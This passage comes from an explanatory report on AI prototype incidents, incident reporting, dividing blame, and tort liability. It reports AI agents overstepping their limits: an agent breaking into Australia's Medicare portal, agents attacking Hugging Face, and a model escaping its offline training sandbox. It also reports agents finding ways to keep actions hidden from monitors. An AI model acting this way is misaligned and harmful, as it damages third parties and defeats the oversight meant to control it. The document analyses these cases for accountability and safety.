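Courts can also order a company to stop. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to The National Law Review (2026).

### Keeping the evidence

Once the system has stopped, the developer should preserve the evidence before repairing anything. Switching off an agent's virtual computer can erase the computer's memory, so it is better to freeze the machine, cut its connections and copy it. For a robot, staff should save the video, the sensor logs and the exact version of the software. In the EU, a developer that has to report a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later investigation.

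Developers can also use old records to find harm that nobody noticed at the time. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began searching its past training and test runs for other break-ins. By October the search covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Many of those organisations might never have found out if OpenAI had deleted its logs after each test.

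### The Medicare portal

One of those incidents involved Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

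Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
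| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber agencies have been told | 92 |

OpenAI did not notice the breach for 54 days. For the next 29 days it knew but told nobody in the Australian government, which is harder to defend. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

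That reason has some merit, because an early warning can be wrong, and a government that hears about a breach of its health system may alarm millions of people over nothing. But OpenAI could have reported the hole in the portal in August and the rest later. Anyone else could have used the hole in the meantime, and Services Australia couldn't close it without knowing about it. Kwon conceded that it is "better to inform even with partial information".

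OpenAI also sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The government caused some of the later delay, since its cyber staff did not begin checking the report until after the weekend. A developer that has broken into an organisation's computers should telephone that organisation's security team, and also the national cyber agency if the victim is a government. It should keep trying until a person replies.

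In its first message, the developer should explain what the system did and when, which accounts and addresses it used, what the developer doesn't yet know, and whom to call. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Victims in that position depend entirely on the developer's honesty, which is a good reason to make reporting compulsory.

OpenAI apologised at the hearing. It promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, give them regular updates, and review its agents' tests back to November 2025, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. It also said it would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and began considering whether the hack had broken Australian law. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, so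 the case had not led to any new legal duty by the start of December.

### Reporting deadlines and repair

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer generally has 15 days to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if somebody has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. California also allows 15 days for critical safety incidents, which the November report proposes cutting to 48 hours. A 48-hour limit would have brought the Medicare report forward by about four weeks if the incident had qualified. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the deadline runs only from when the developer finds out.

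After the authorities have been told, somebody still has to replace the victim's stolen credentials, check which files have changed and close the security hole. The developer has the agent's logs, so it can often do part of this work faster than the victim can. It should offer to pay for the rest without waiting for a court to order it. When the harm is physical, repair begins with medical help.

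Repairs can also benefit people the prototype never reached. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the mistake in February, before anyone knew that it created a security hole, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

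### When to restart

A developer should restart the system only when it understands what failed, has tested the repair against the original failure, and has looked for similar faults elsewhere. OpenAI's first restart in July did not meet the last condition, because OpenAI had repaired only the flaws it knew about.

After the attack on Hugging Face, the developer was more careful. It paused all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided separately for each kind of work whether to resume it. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer.

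On 20 September, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to get outside its offline environment, and OpenAI paused frontier training again. Training and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

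Uber paused testing for nine months after the Tempe crash. It published a safety report in November 2018, before resuming on a short route in Pittsburgh, in daylight and good weather. In 2026, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models.

| | Uber, 2018 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main repairs | Two people in each car, emergency braking switched on, a camera watching the operator | Software flaws fixed, isolation tightened, monitoring and shutdown systems improved | New rules for testers, and a classifier that blocks escape attempts |
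| Limits after restarting | 25 mph | No live internet in frontier training | No internet unless staff can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope |
| Outside involvement | Pennsylvania's transport department authorised the tests | METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year | Partners had to accept the rules; METR is to investigate the incidents |

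Uber's 25 mph limit reduced the harm a remaining fault could do, since a car at that speed is much less likely to kill somebody. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly tried to keep their agents away from other people's computers. This is reasonable because an agent on the internet has no equivalent of a safe speed, but it means that preventing harm depends entirely on the isolation.

OpenAI tested that isolation by having teams of its own agents try to break out. They found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI says it then fixed. OpenAI has made such attacks part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed, according to the statement in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026). But finding so many flaws is also a reason to expect that others remain.

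In the statement that The Tribune quotes, the company claims only that the tests revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. The restart therefore relied on the monitors to catch any agent that found a harder route. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that their earlier review had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A stricter restart condition would have required them to do so before training resumed.

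OpenAI intends to keep frontier training offline until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not said what safeguards would be enough, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out. It should write that condition down now, just as a developer sets stopping rules before a trial, because a team that wants to train a better web-browsing agent will later find it easy to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

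## Dividing responsibility among designers, testers and deployers

Once the system has stopped and the victim knows what happened, the organisations behind a trial often blame one another, and several of them may be right. For example, Anthropic and its contractor Irregular could each have prevented the break-ins by checking whether their supposedly offline test had an internet connection.

### A procedure for dividing responsibility

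A reviewer can start by listing the decisions without which the harm would not have happened, including decisions to do nothing. For each one, the reviewer should ask:

1. Who made it?
2. What did they know, and what should they have known?
3. What could they have changed?
4. What did their role require?
5. Who gained from it?

A precise description of the harm makes responsibility easier to divide. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, notes that it may be impossible to trace any one person's part in something as broad as the environmental damage from an oil spill. It is easier to find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well.

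Sometimes two failures happen together and either alone would have been enough to cause the accident. If a robot's camera and brakes both fail, the maker of each can say that the accident would have happened anyway. Thompson counts a decision as a cause if it would have been necessary for the accident had the other failure not occurred.

Roles matter most when assigning responsibility for omissions. If nobody at a hospital tested a robot in sunlight, only the testers neglected their job.

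The question about gain is the least useful for assigning blame. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (Søgaard and Stamatiou, 2025) discusses the argument that developers who profit from a neural network's successes should also answer for its failures. As they point out, this seems to make developers responsible for everything the network does, so it can't separate careful developers from careless ones. But gain can reveal a motive for cutting corners, and it is a fair reason to make someone pay compensation when nobody is to blame.

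### An invented hospital trial

A developer is testing a prototype robot that carries laundry around a hospital. The robot's designers know that low sun can blind the camera, so they hire a firm to test the robot in sunlight. The firm runs out of time, tests it only under lamps, and reports that it passed "in all lighting". The trial plan restricts the robot to the basement, but the hospital sends it across a glass footbridge full of visitors.

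Lena, a safety operator employed by the hospital, walks behind the robot. One afternoon she looks down to answer a message from a ward, as the hospital has told her to. The robot knocks over a visitor, Mrs Abara, who breaks her hip.

| Decision | Knowledge | Alternative | Role | Gain | Share of blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers rely on one camera | Knew about low sun, but believed the test report | Fit a second sensor | Make the robot safe for the trial | A cheaper robot | 25% |
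| Tester reports a test it never ran | Knew the report was false | Admit the gap | Report accurately | Its fee, on time | 40% |
| Hospital changes the route and gives Lena messages to answer | Knew the plan said basement only | Ask the developer first | Keep to the plan | Ten minutes a trip | 25% |
| Lena looks down | Knew she should watch | Stop the robot before reading | Watch the robot | Nothing | 10% |

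The percentages are judgements, and another careful reviewer might give the tester 30%. Giving Lena a larger share than the tester would be hard to justify, because the tester knowingly misled everyone else.

Changing one fact at a time shows what the shares depend on.

| Changed fact | Designers | Tester | Hospital | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| The tester admits it skipped sunlight, and the designers go ahead anyway | 65% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
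| The hospital asks about the footbridge, and the designers approve it | 45% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Lena is watching a film instead of answering the ward | 25% | 35% | 20% | 20% |
| Lena presses the stop button at once, but it takes three seconds to work | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| The camera fails because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed | 0% | 0% | 70% | 30% |

If the tester is honest, the designers take on the tester's whole share, because they now know what they are risking. In the last row, the hospital's share rises from 25% to 70%, although it has behaved no worse, because the shares must add up to 100% even though the total amount of blame is not fixed.

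In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had fifty participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants scored each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so the total could exceed 100. On average, they gave the AI 78 and the user 45. A reviewer should likewise judge each party's conduct separately, and convert the judgements into shares only when costs must be divided.

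### Many hands

In a real trial, each row of the table might represent thirty people. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) calls this the problem of many hands: when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996 and identified three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022).

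One way to avoid the problem is to blame only the organisation. Thompson accepts fining organisations, but objects that blaming them alone treats all their members as equally guilty or equally innocent. He thinks we can find more individuals responsible than people usually suppose if we reject some familiar excuses.

If a tester could excuse signing a false report because a colleague would otherwise have signed it, the colleague could use the same excuse, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson argues that an executive who didn't know about the missing sunlight test can still be responsible if he should have known that staff under strong pressure to finish quickly tend to cut corners. Managers who say they had no choice usually did have options, but disliked all of them.

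Even so, the blame that each person deserves can seem small compared with the harm. Mrs Abara's broken hip, for example, may have resulted from slight carelessness by fifty people. Thompson proposes appointing people to oversee how the organisation works and correct its weaknesses, so that it is clear whom to blame if those weaknesses go uncorrected. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best-informed people are usually insiders.

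For a field trial, this could mean naming one person who must approve every change of route. The hospital is at fault if it doesn't ask her, and she is at fault if she approves the footbridge without looking at it. She should also have to answer Mrs Abara's questions. *Find the Gap* observes that the people inside such systems rarely have roles that make them answerable to those they may harm.

### The responsibility gap

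Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm a machine causes. On his account, a person is responsible only for what she controls, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

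A machine that keeps learning while it works can change its own rules, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. He thinks it would be unjust to blame anyone who lacked enough control over the machine. He concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

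This argument is much weaker for a prototype. Its developer may be unable to predict what it will do, but can decide whether to test it around people. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, but adds that there might have been no safe alternative. The developer of a prototype can nearly always keep testing it indoors, which is a safe alternative.

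Matthias also says that statistics about a machine don't help to settle responsibility, because they don't guarantee that it will be free of errors. But a developer can take precautions without a guarantee. Knowing that a robot may fail once in 1,000 hours is reason enough to have somebody follow it with a stop button.

Søgaard and Stamatiou accept that neural networks are unpredictable but deny that they have created a new responsibility gap. Training starts from random numbers and ends at one of possibly billions of solutions, so developers can't sort a network's outputs into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones. That seems to leave developers responsible for all of the outputs or none. Søgaard and Stamatiou argue that this difficulty is an old one, because people can't sort the consequences of their own actions this way either.

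Their premise seems too strong. In one of their examples, a spam filter catches an email with a child's positive HIV test, and the child dies untreated. Although the developer could not have predicted that particular email, it was predictable that the filter would sometimes hide an important message, and that is usually enough for negligence.

They also report the philosopher Peter Königs's condition that a gap can exist only if the harm did not result from carelessness or malice. A reviewer should therefore work through the whole table before declaring a gap. In the hospital trial, the hospital is to blame for changing the route even if nobody could have discovered the camera fault.

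Some accidents will still be nobody's fault. Even then, a developer can owe the victims compensation and an explanation, which can include opening its logs. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* reports the worry that victims of such accidents would have no moral right to compensation, but that doesn't follow from the lack of fault.

Matthias has since put more emphasis on corporate power. In a 2023 Irish Times interview, he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

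### Who answers for an AI agent

The break-ins of 2026 revived this debate. Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody could yet say who was liable when an agent hacked a company without being told to. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent may commit a crime for which nobody is responsible, because the agent is not a legal person and its users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over it.

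In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) is more optimistic about tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs. He argues that AI agents are largely similar to traditional products, so courts need to refine existing rules rather than replace them. For example, it can be hard to prove that an AI system caused an injury, but courts already face this problem when a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment. He also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

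These views are compatible, because serious crimes usually require intent or knowledge, while negligence requires only carelessness. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, which would help it against many criminal charges but much less against a claim for damages.

Agents make it harder to trace who contributed what. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across their owners, users and designers, and it leaves open who should be held accountable. If all the agents belong to one developer, as OpenAI's did, an outsider can at least hold that developer to account. Assigning responsibility would be harder if two companies' agents triggered each other's behaviour.

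*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that each component in a chain is responsible for what it accepts from the one before. If a software tool returns false results, the agent using it should reject them. Applied to people, this rule would hold the robot's designers responsible for trusting the tester's report. That is fair if the designers could have asked for the sunlight recordings, but unfair to Lena, who had no way to check.

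*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) recommends keeping records that connect each component to a responsible party. After a harm, each party is scored from 0 to 1 on several weighted dimensions of responsibility. The records would be useful, but the scores can look more objective than they are. Suppose the designers score 0.9 for knowledge and 0.4 for failing in their role, and the tester scores 0.5 and 0.9. With equal weights, the tester has the higher overall score, 0.70 against 0.65. If knowledge counts double, the designers do, at 0.73 against 0.63.

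Some agents may have no identifiable owner, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that looking for a responsible human or company may then be futile. A prototype has an owner, but the victim may not know who it is. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first.

### The moral crumple zone

Newspapers would probably assign Lena more than her 10% of the responsibility. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the human nearest to a failed automated system, even if that person had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

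One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. A misleading reading led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had kept the reactor running while a clogged pipe caused trouble for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times attributed it primarily to human error in a front-page headline.

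Elish sees the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane's had not yet been replaced. News reports focused on the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft.

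Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made the machine report that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. The press and the lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the technicians could not have seen the fault, and partly because investigators had spent months studying the causes before the public heard about the accidents.

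A sceptic can reply that the person nearest an accident is sometimes badly at fault. In Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez had started playing a television show before she drove off. Also, Elish studied how people perceive accidents, not how courts decide cases, so her examples don't show that any particular verdict was wrong. A reviewer still has to ask what the operator knew and could have changed.

Carro and Lagnado found mixed evidence about whether people are too quick to blame humans. Their participants blamed the AI more than the user when the AI chose to hack banks, but blamed the user more when he had ordered the hacking. When the experimenters swapped the roles, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even for the same action. Adding the developer to the story reduced the causal role that participants gave the user, which suggests that emphasizing the developer's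 role could help an operator's legal defense.

Reviewers can guard against the bias by going through the decisions in the order people made them, starting with the design. By the time they reach Lena, they will already know about the camera, the false report and the messages from the ward. The trial plan should also record beforehand which failures an operator can realistically catch.

### When an engineer has done enough

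Suppose Tom, one of the robot's designers, wants to fit a second sensor and his manager refuses. Following her instruction excuses him if he has no good reason to think the robot dangerous without the sensor. Companies could hardly function if every engineer had a veto, so following her instruction also largely excuses him if she knows everything he knows, has the authority to decide, and makes a choice that a reasonable engineer could accept.

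Instructions don't excuse deception. If a manager at the testing firm told an employee to write "in all lighting", the employee shares the blame, because she knew that people would rely on the report. Fear for her job would excuse her only partly.

Raising a concern is usually enough if it is specific, in writing, and reaches somebody who can act on it. For example, a team member who finds that low sun blinds the camera should report exactly that and attach the video. A casual remark about being "a bit worried" isn't enough, and neither is an email to a colleague with no say in the trial. If the danger is serious and the team member can halt the trial, they should do that instead of sending an email.

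How far an engineer must go after warning his manager depends on the danger. If a hospital robot might scratch a door, he can leave the decision to her. If it might knock over frail patients and she ignores him, he should go to whoever is in charge of safety, and then to the hospital or a regulator. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers similarly requires engineers to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if their judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property.

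Many people who build AI systems have no engineering licence to lose if they ignore the rule. An engineer who goes to outsiders can also lose his job, and legal protection for whistleblowers varies from place to place. It would be harsh to blame Tom as much for not going to outsiders as for never warning his manager. But he should not approve a trial he believes is unsafe, because other people will take his signature as evidence that it is safe.

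His warning also affects his manager's responsibility. Once she has read it, she can't say she didn't know. If she tells her staff to stop putting such warnings in writing, her later ignorance is deliberate and doesn't excuse her.

### How the law splits the bill

Courts often have to express responsibility as percentages to decide how much each party pays. Suppose a court awards a victim $10 million and finds the developer 50% responsible, the tester 30% and the deployer 20%. The developer, a start-up, is insolvent and can pay nothing.

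Under several liability, each party owes the victim only its own share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, and a party that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the others.

| Rule | Developer pays | Tester pays | Deployer pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, if everyone can pay | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | $10 million |
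| Several liability, developer insolvent | $0 | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Joint and several liability, developer insolvent | $0 | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million |

The last row assumes that the tester and the deployer divide the missing $5 million in proportion to their shares, 3 to 2. Not every legal system divides a shortfall this way. If the tester had paid the victim in full and could recover only the deployer's original share, it would bear $8 million.

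English law generally makes parties who cause the same damage jointly and severally liable, while Arizona mostly uses several liability. In California, liability is generally joint for economic losses, such as medical bills, and several for non-economic ones, such as pain. If a California victim were awarded $10 million, $6 million of it for economic losses, and the only defendant able to pay were half at fault, the victim would receive the full $6 million but only half of the other $4 million, for a total of $8 million.

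Joint and several liability can be harsh on a tester that was only slightly careless, but several liability makes the victim bear the cost of the developer's insolvency. Unlike the victim, the tester chose to work with the developer and could have asked to see its insurance first. This is a good reason to prefer joint and several liability for field trials, since many prototypes come from young companies that one serious injury could bankrupt.

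Lena would rarely pay her own 10% share, because the hospital, as her employer, would probably be vicariously liable for it in addition to its own 25%.

### What a contract can and can't shift

A developer and a tester can agree in advance who will bear the cost of an accident, often through an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse the other party. If the developer has indemnified the tester and everyone can pay, the developer reimburses the tester's $3 million and bears $8 million in total.

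The victim never signed this contract, so it does not reduce what she can claim. She can still sue the tester, which then has to recover the money from the developer. If the developer is insolvent, the indemnity is worth little, and under joint and several liability the tester bears $6 million. A tester should therefore insist that the developer buy insurance that covers them both.

A clause that caps the tester's liability at its fee of, say, $200,000 can likewise limit what the developer recovers from the tester, but not what Mrs Abara recovers. Courts may also refuse to enforce such clauses in cases of fraud or gross negligence, so the firm that reported a sunlight test it never ran could lose the cap's protection even against the developer.

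A contract can't transfer criminal guilt or moral blame. A developer that knows its camera fails in low sun is still culpable for the harm this causes, even if it pays another company to accept the risk.

A contract can, however, change what each party has to do, and therefore what it can be blamed for not doing. If the contract makes the tester responsible for checking that a sandbox is offline, the tester bears a larger share of the blame when nobody checks. The developer keeps some responsibility for choosing a competent tester and for acting on any warning signs. The contract should name the person who makes the check and require them to send the developer the result before each run, so that neither company can assume the other has done it.

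## Legal liability for damage caused during a test

Companies can agree by contract which of them will reimburse the other, but an injured third party still needs a legal rule that makes one of them pay. She can try to show that the developer was careless, that the prototype was a defective product, or that the developer should pay for harm from this kind of activity even if it was careful. Judges developed these rules mostly for finished goods and human conduct, so each is hard to apply to a prototype.

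### Negligence and the meaning of careful testing

In a negligence case, the claimant must identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and show that it would probably have prevented the injury. This is manageable for a delivery robot, because an engineer can explain how to test a brake, but it is harder for an AI agent. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that a claimant would first have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training and containing an advanced model. Even developers can't verify whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals they intended, and the defendant holds the relevant evidence.

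Weil thought Hugging Face would struggle to prove fault. Its strongest argument would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably in relaxing the models' safeguards, but a court might decide the test was worth the risk. He wrote in July, a month before OpenAI published its account of the earlier warnings. Hugging Face could now point to the restart of 7 July, two days after OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the package service. A court could find the restart careless without deciding how AI agents should be tested in general.

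Sometimes an accident is evidence of carelessness. In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window onto a man in the street. He won without proving what had gone wrong inside, because barrels rarely fall on people unless somebody has been careless. Someone harmed by a prototype can't easily use this argument, since prototypes fail even when the people testing them are careful.

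In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" to get round this. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or a deliberate wrong, the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Hugging Face would then need to show little more than the break-in, though OpenAI could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

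Negligence law also protects people's bodies and property much better than their finances. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover damages for negligence if they had lost only income. Hugging Face could argue that the agents damaged its property by altering its servers, but OpenAI could reply that the main loss was the cost of the clean-up. Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

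### Industry standards as evidence

Following a published standard is some evidence that a developer took care, and a developer that ignores one has to explain why. In a case like Tempe, a claimant could compare the company's supervision with the industry's guidance on safety operators. But a standard rarely settles whether a developer was careful enough. In 1928, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The crews would have received the forecast if they had had working radios, but few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

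There was little published guidance on isolating hacking agents before July 2026. Anthropic has since required testers to check from inside the sandbox that it is offline, and a claimant could cite that rule against a developer that skips the check next year. The rule is weaker evidence against a developer that ran its test in May, because courts judge care by what people knew at the time. Even so, a developer could have thought to try loading a web page from inside the sandbox without a published standard.

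A developer's own policies can also count against it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies. American courts usually admit such policies as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard of care. If the policies set that standard, a company that promised its staff extra precautions could be worse off than one that promised nothing.

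California does not let a claimant use a defendant's later precautions to prove earlier negligence. A claimant therefore can't use OpenAI's new network isolation to prove that the old arrangement was careless, but might use it to rebut a claim that better isolation was impossible. The rule is worth having because without it, a developer's lawyers might advise it to leave the security flaw unfixed until the trial was over.

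### Product liability and the unsold prototype

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without proof that it was careless. This rule is harder to apply to a prototype because nobody has bought it. When California's Supreme Court adopted strict product liability in 1963, in a case about a home power tool, it described the rule as covering an article that the manufacturer "places on the market".

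Strict product liability doesn't always require a sale. In *Delaney v. Towmotor* (1964), a federal appeals court applied it to a forklift truck that the manufacturer had provided to a stevedoring company without selling it. By the same reasoning, a start-up that lends its delivery robot to a supermarket for a month may have supplied a product, though it probably hasn't if its own staff run the robot. The argument that a product was supplied is weaker still for OpenAI's research model, because nobody chose to let it leave the company's control. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment among the gaps in product liability.

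Claimants also have to persuade the court that software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output.

A bystander can reply that two of the usual reasons for strict product liability apply at least as well to a test, since she can't inspect the robot and its maker knows far more about how it might fail. A third reason is that a manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries over the price of everything it sells, but a start-up with one prototype has no sales to spread it over.

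### Why employer liability does not reach AI agents

Weil explains that OpenAI would have been vicariously liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, however carefully it had hired and trained that person. It is not vicariously liable for its AI agents, because they are not employees or legal persons and owe nobody a duty of care, so in law they have committed no wrong for which OpenAI could be liable. In Weil's view, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not make OpenAI liable either, since it covers people who "intentionally" enter a computer without authorisation.

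OpenAI is liable for any negligence by its human staff, including the people who restarted the tests, but the claimant still has to prove that they were careless.

Weil thinks that if a legislature gave AI systems the same duties as people, a developer would be liable for wrongs an agent commits in pursuit of its assigned task, but not for those it commits in pursuit of its own goals. He compares the developer to a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not if the bouncer leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI would probably be liable under this rule because its agents were trying to do well on an exercise it had set them. Some of the agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of the task, but an employer can be liable even when an employee disobeys instructions. In 1862, an English court held a bus company liable after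 its driver cut across a rival's bus, although the company had expressly told him not to.

Extending employer liability would work best for acts like hacking, which are wrong no matter who does them. It would be harder to apply to an agent that was careless, since a court would have to decide whether to compare it with a reasonable person or a reasonable machine.

Weil reports that legislators in Rhode Island and New York have introduced bills that avoid the question of whether an AI system is a legal person. Under these bills, a developer would be liable, however careful it had been, if its AI system did something that would be a civil wrong for a human and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the act or was negligent.

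### Strict liability for dangerous activities

American courts already impose strict liability for some activities, including blasting and crop dusting. The claimant has to prove that the defendant carried on such an activity, and that the danger which puts it in this category caused her harm. Weil argues that developing frontier AI belongs there too. His argument has four steps:

1. The law imposes strict liability on activities that remain dangerous despite reasonable care.
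2. Frontier AI development remains dangerous despite reasonable care.
3. Victims will often be unable to prove that a developer was careless.
4. Strict liability would give developers a reason to cut risk wherever this is cheapest.

The first step is right, but judges interpret the category narrowly. They also consider how serious the harm is likely to be, how common the activity is, and how valuable it is to the community.

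Weil supports the second step with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's written rules forbade its models to behave like this, and it had trained them to comply and set up an isolated test environment, but the attack still happened. When Weil wrote, that looked like a danger that care could not remove, but the later disclosures make it a weaker example. If OpenAI could have prevented the attack by disconnecting one service, negligence law can deal with it. In 1990, a federal appeals court gave a similar reason for refusing to impose strict liability after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The judges thought carelessness had caused the leak and that ordinary care could prevent such leaks.

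The limits of testing offer better support. A careful developer that has watched 3,000 clean runs still can't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, so some risk remains even after it has taken all reasonable care. The risk must also be serious, as it is with dynamite. A delivery robot moving at walking pace probably doesn't meet that standard, but 1,200 hacking agents with their safeguards switched off might.

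The third step is partly right, because the developer holds the logs and nobody has agreed on what careful testing involves. But Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help with the same problem while letting a developer avoid liability if it had been careful. Weil would presumably answer that a careful developer's victim is hurt just as badly as a careless developer's.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to other people. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it does, but collects only some of the benefit, may cancel a worthwhile trial. The table gives figures, in millions of dollars, for two invented trials in which the developer has taken every reasonable precaution.

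| | Developer's gain | Everyone else's gain | Expected harm to bystanders | Overall result | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detector | 1 | 3 | 2 | +2 | Developer cancels | Developer goes ahead |
| Grocery robot | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | Developer cancels | Developer goes ahead |

Negligence works better for the tumour detector, and strict liability works better for the robot. A court could in principle find the developer negligent for running the robot trial at all, but courts usually examine how carefully someone carried out an activity, not whether they should have done it. A government that wants the tumour detector could pay for part of the trial, which seems fairer than leaving injured bystanders to bear their own losses.

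Choi objects that some developers don't know how to prevent the harm. This counts against the fourth step, but these developers can still postpone the field test or make it smaller.

Ramakrishnan also worries that liability in general can discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing what they find, although the public depends on them to do both. This seems to be a problem under negligence as well as under the alternatives. Under negligence, an engineer's report of a fault is evidence of carelessness if her managers ignore it. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay with or without the report, so managers have less reason to discourage her from writing it. Logs that show who caused the damage can be used against the developer under either rule. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government, or neutral experts with real powers, must check developers' work before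 anybody gets hurt.

For most field tests, negligence with something like a malfunction doctrine is probably enough. Weil's case for strict liability is strongest when a test deliberately gives a powerful agent the means to attack strangers, because few companies run such tests and the people at risk did not choose to take part.

### Liability for tests in Europe

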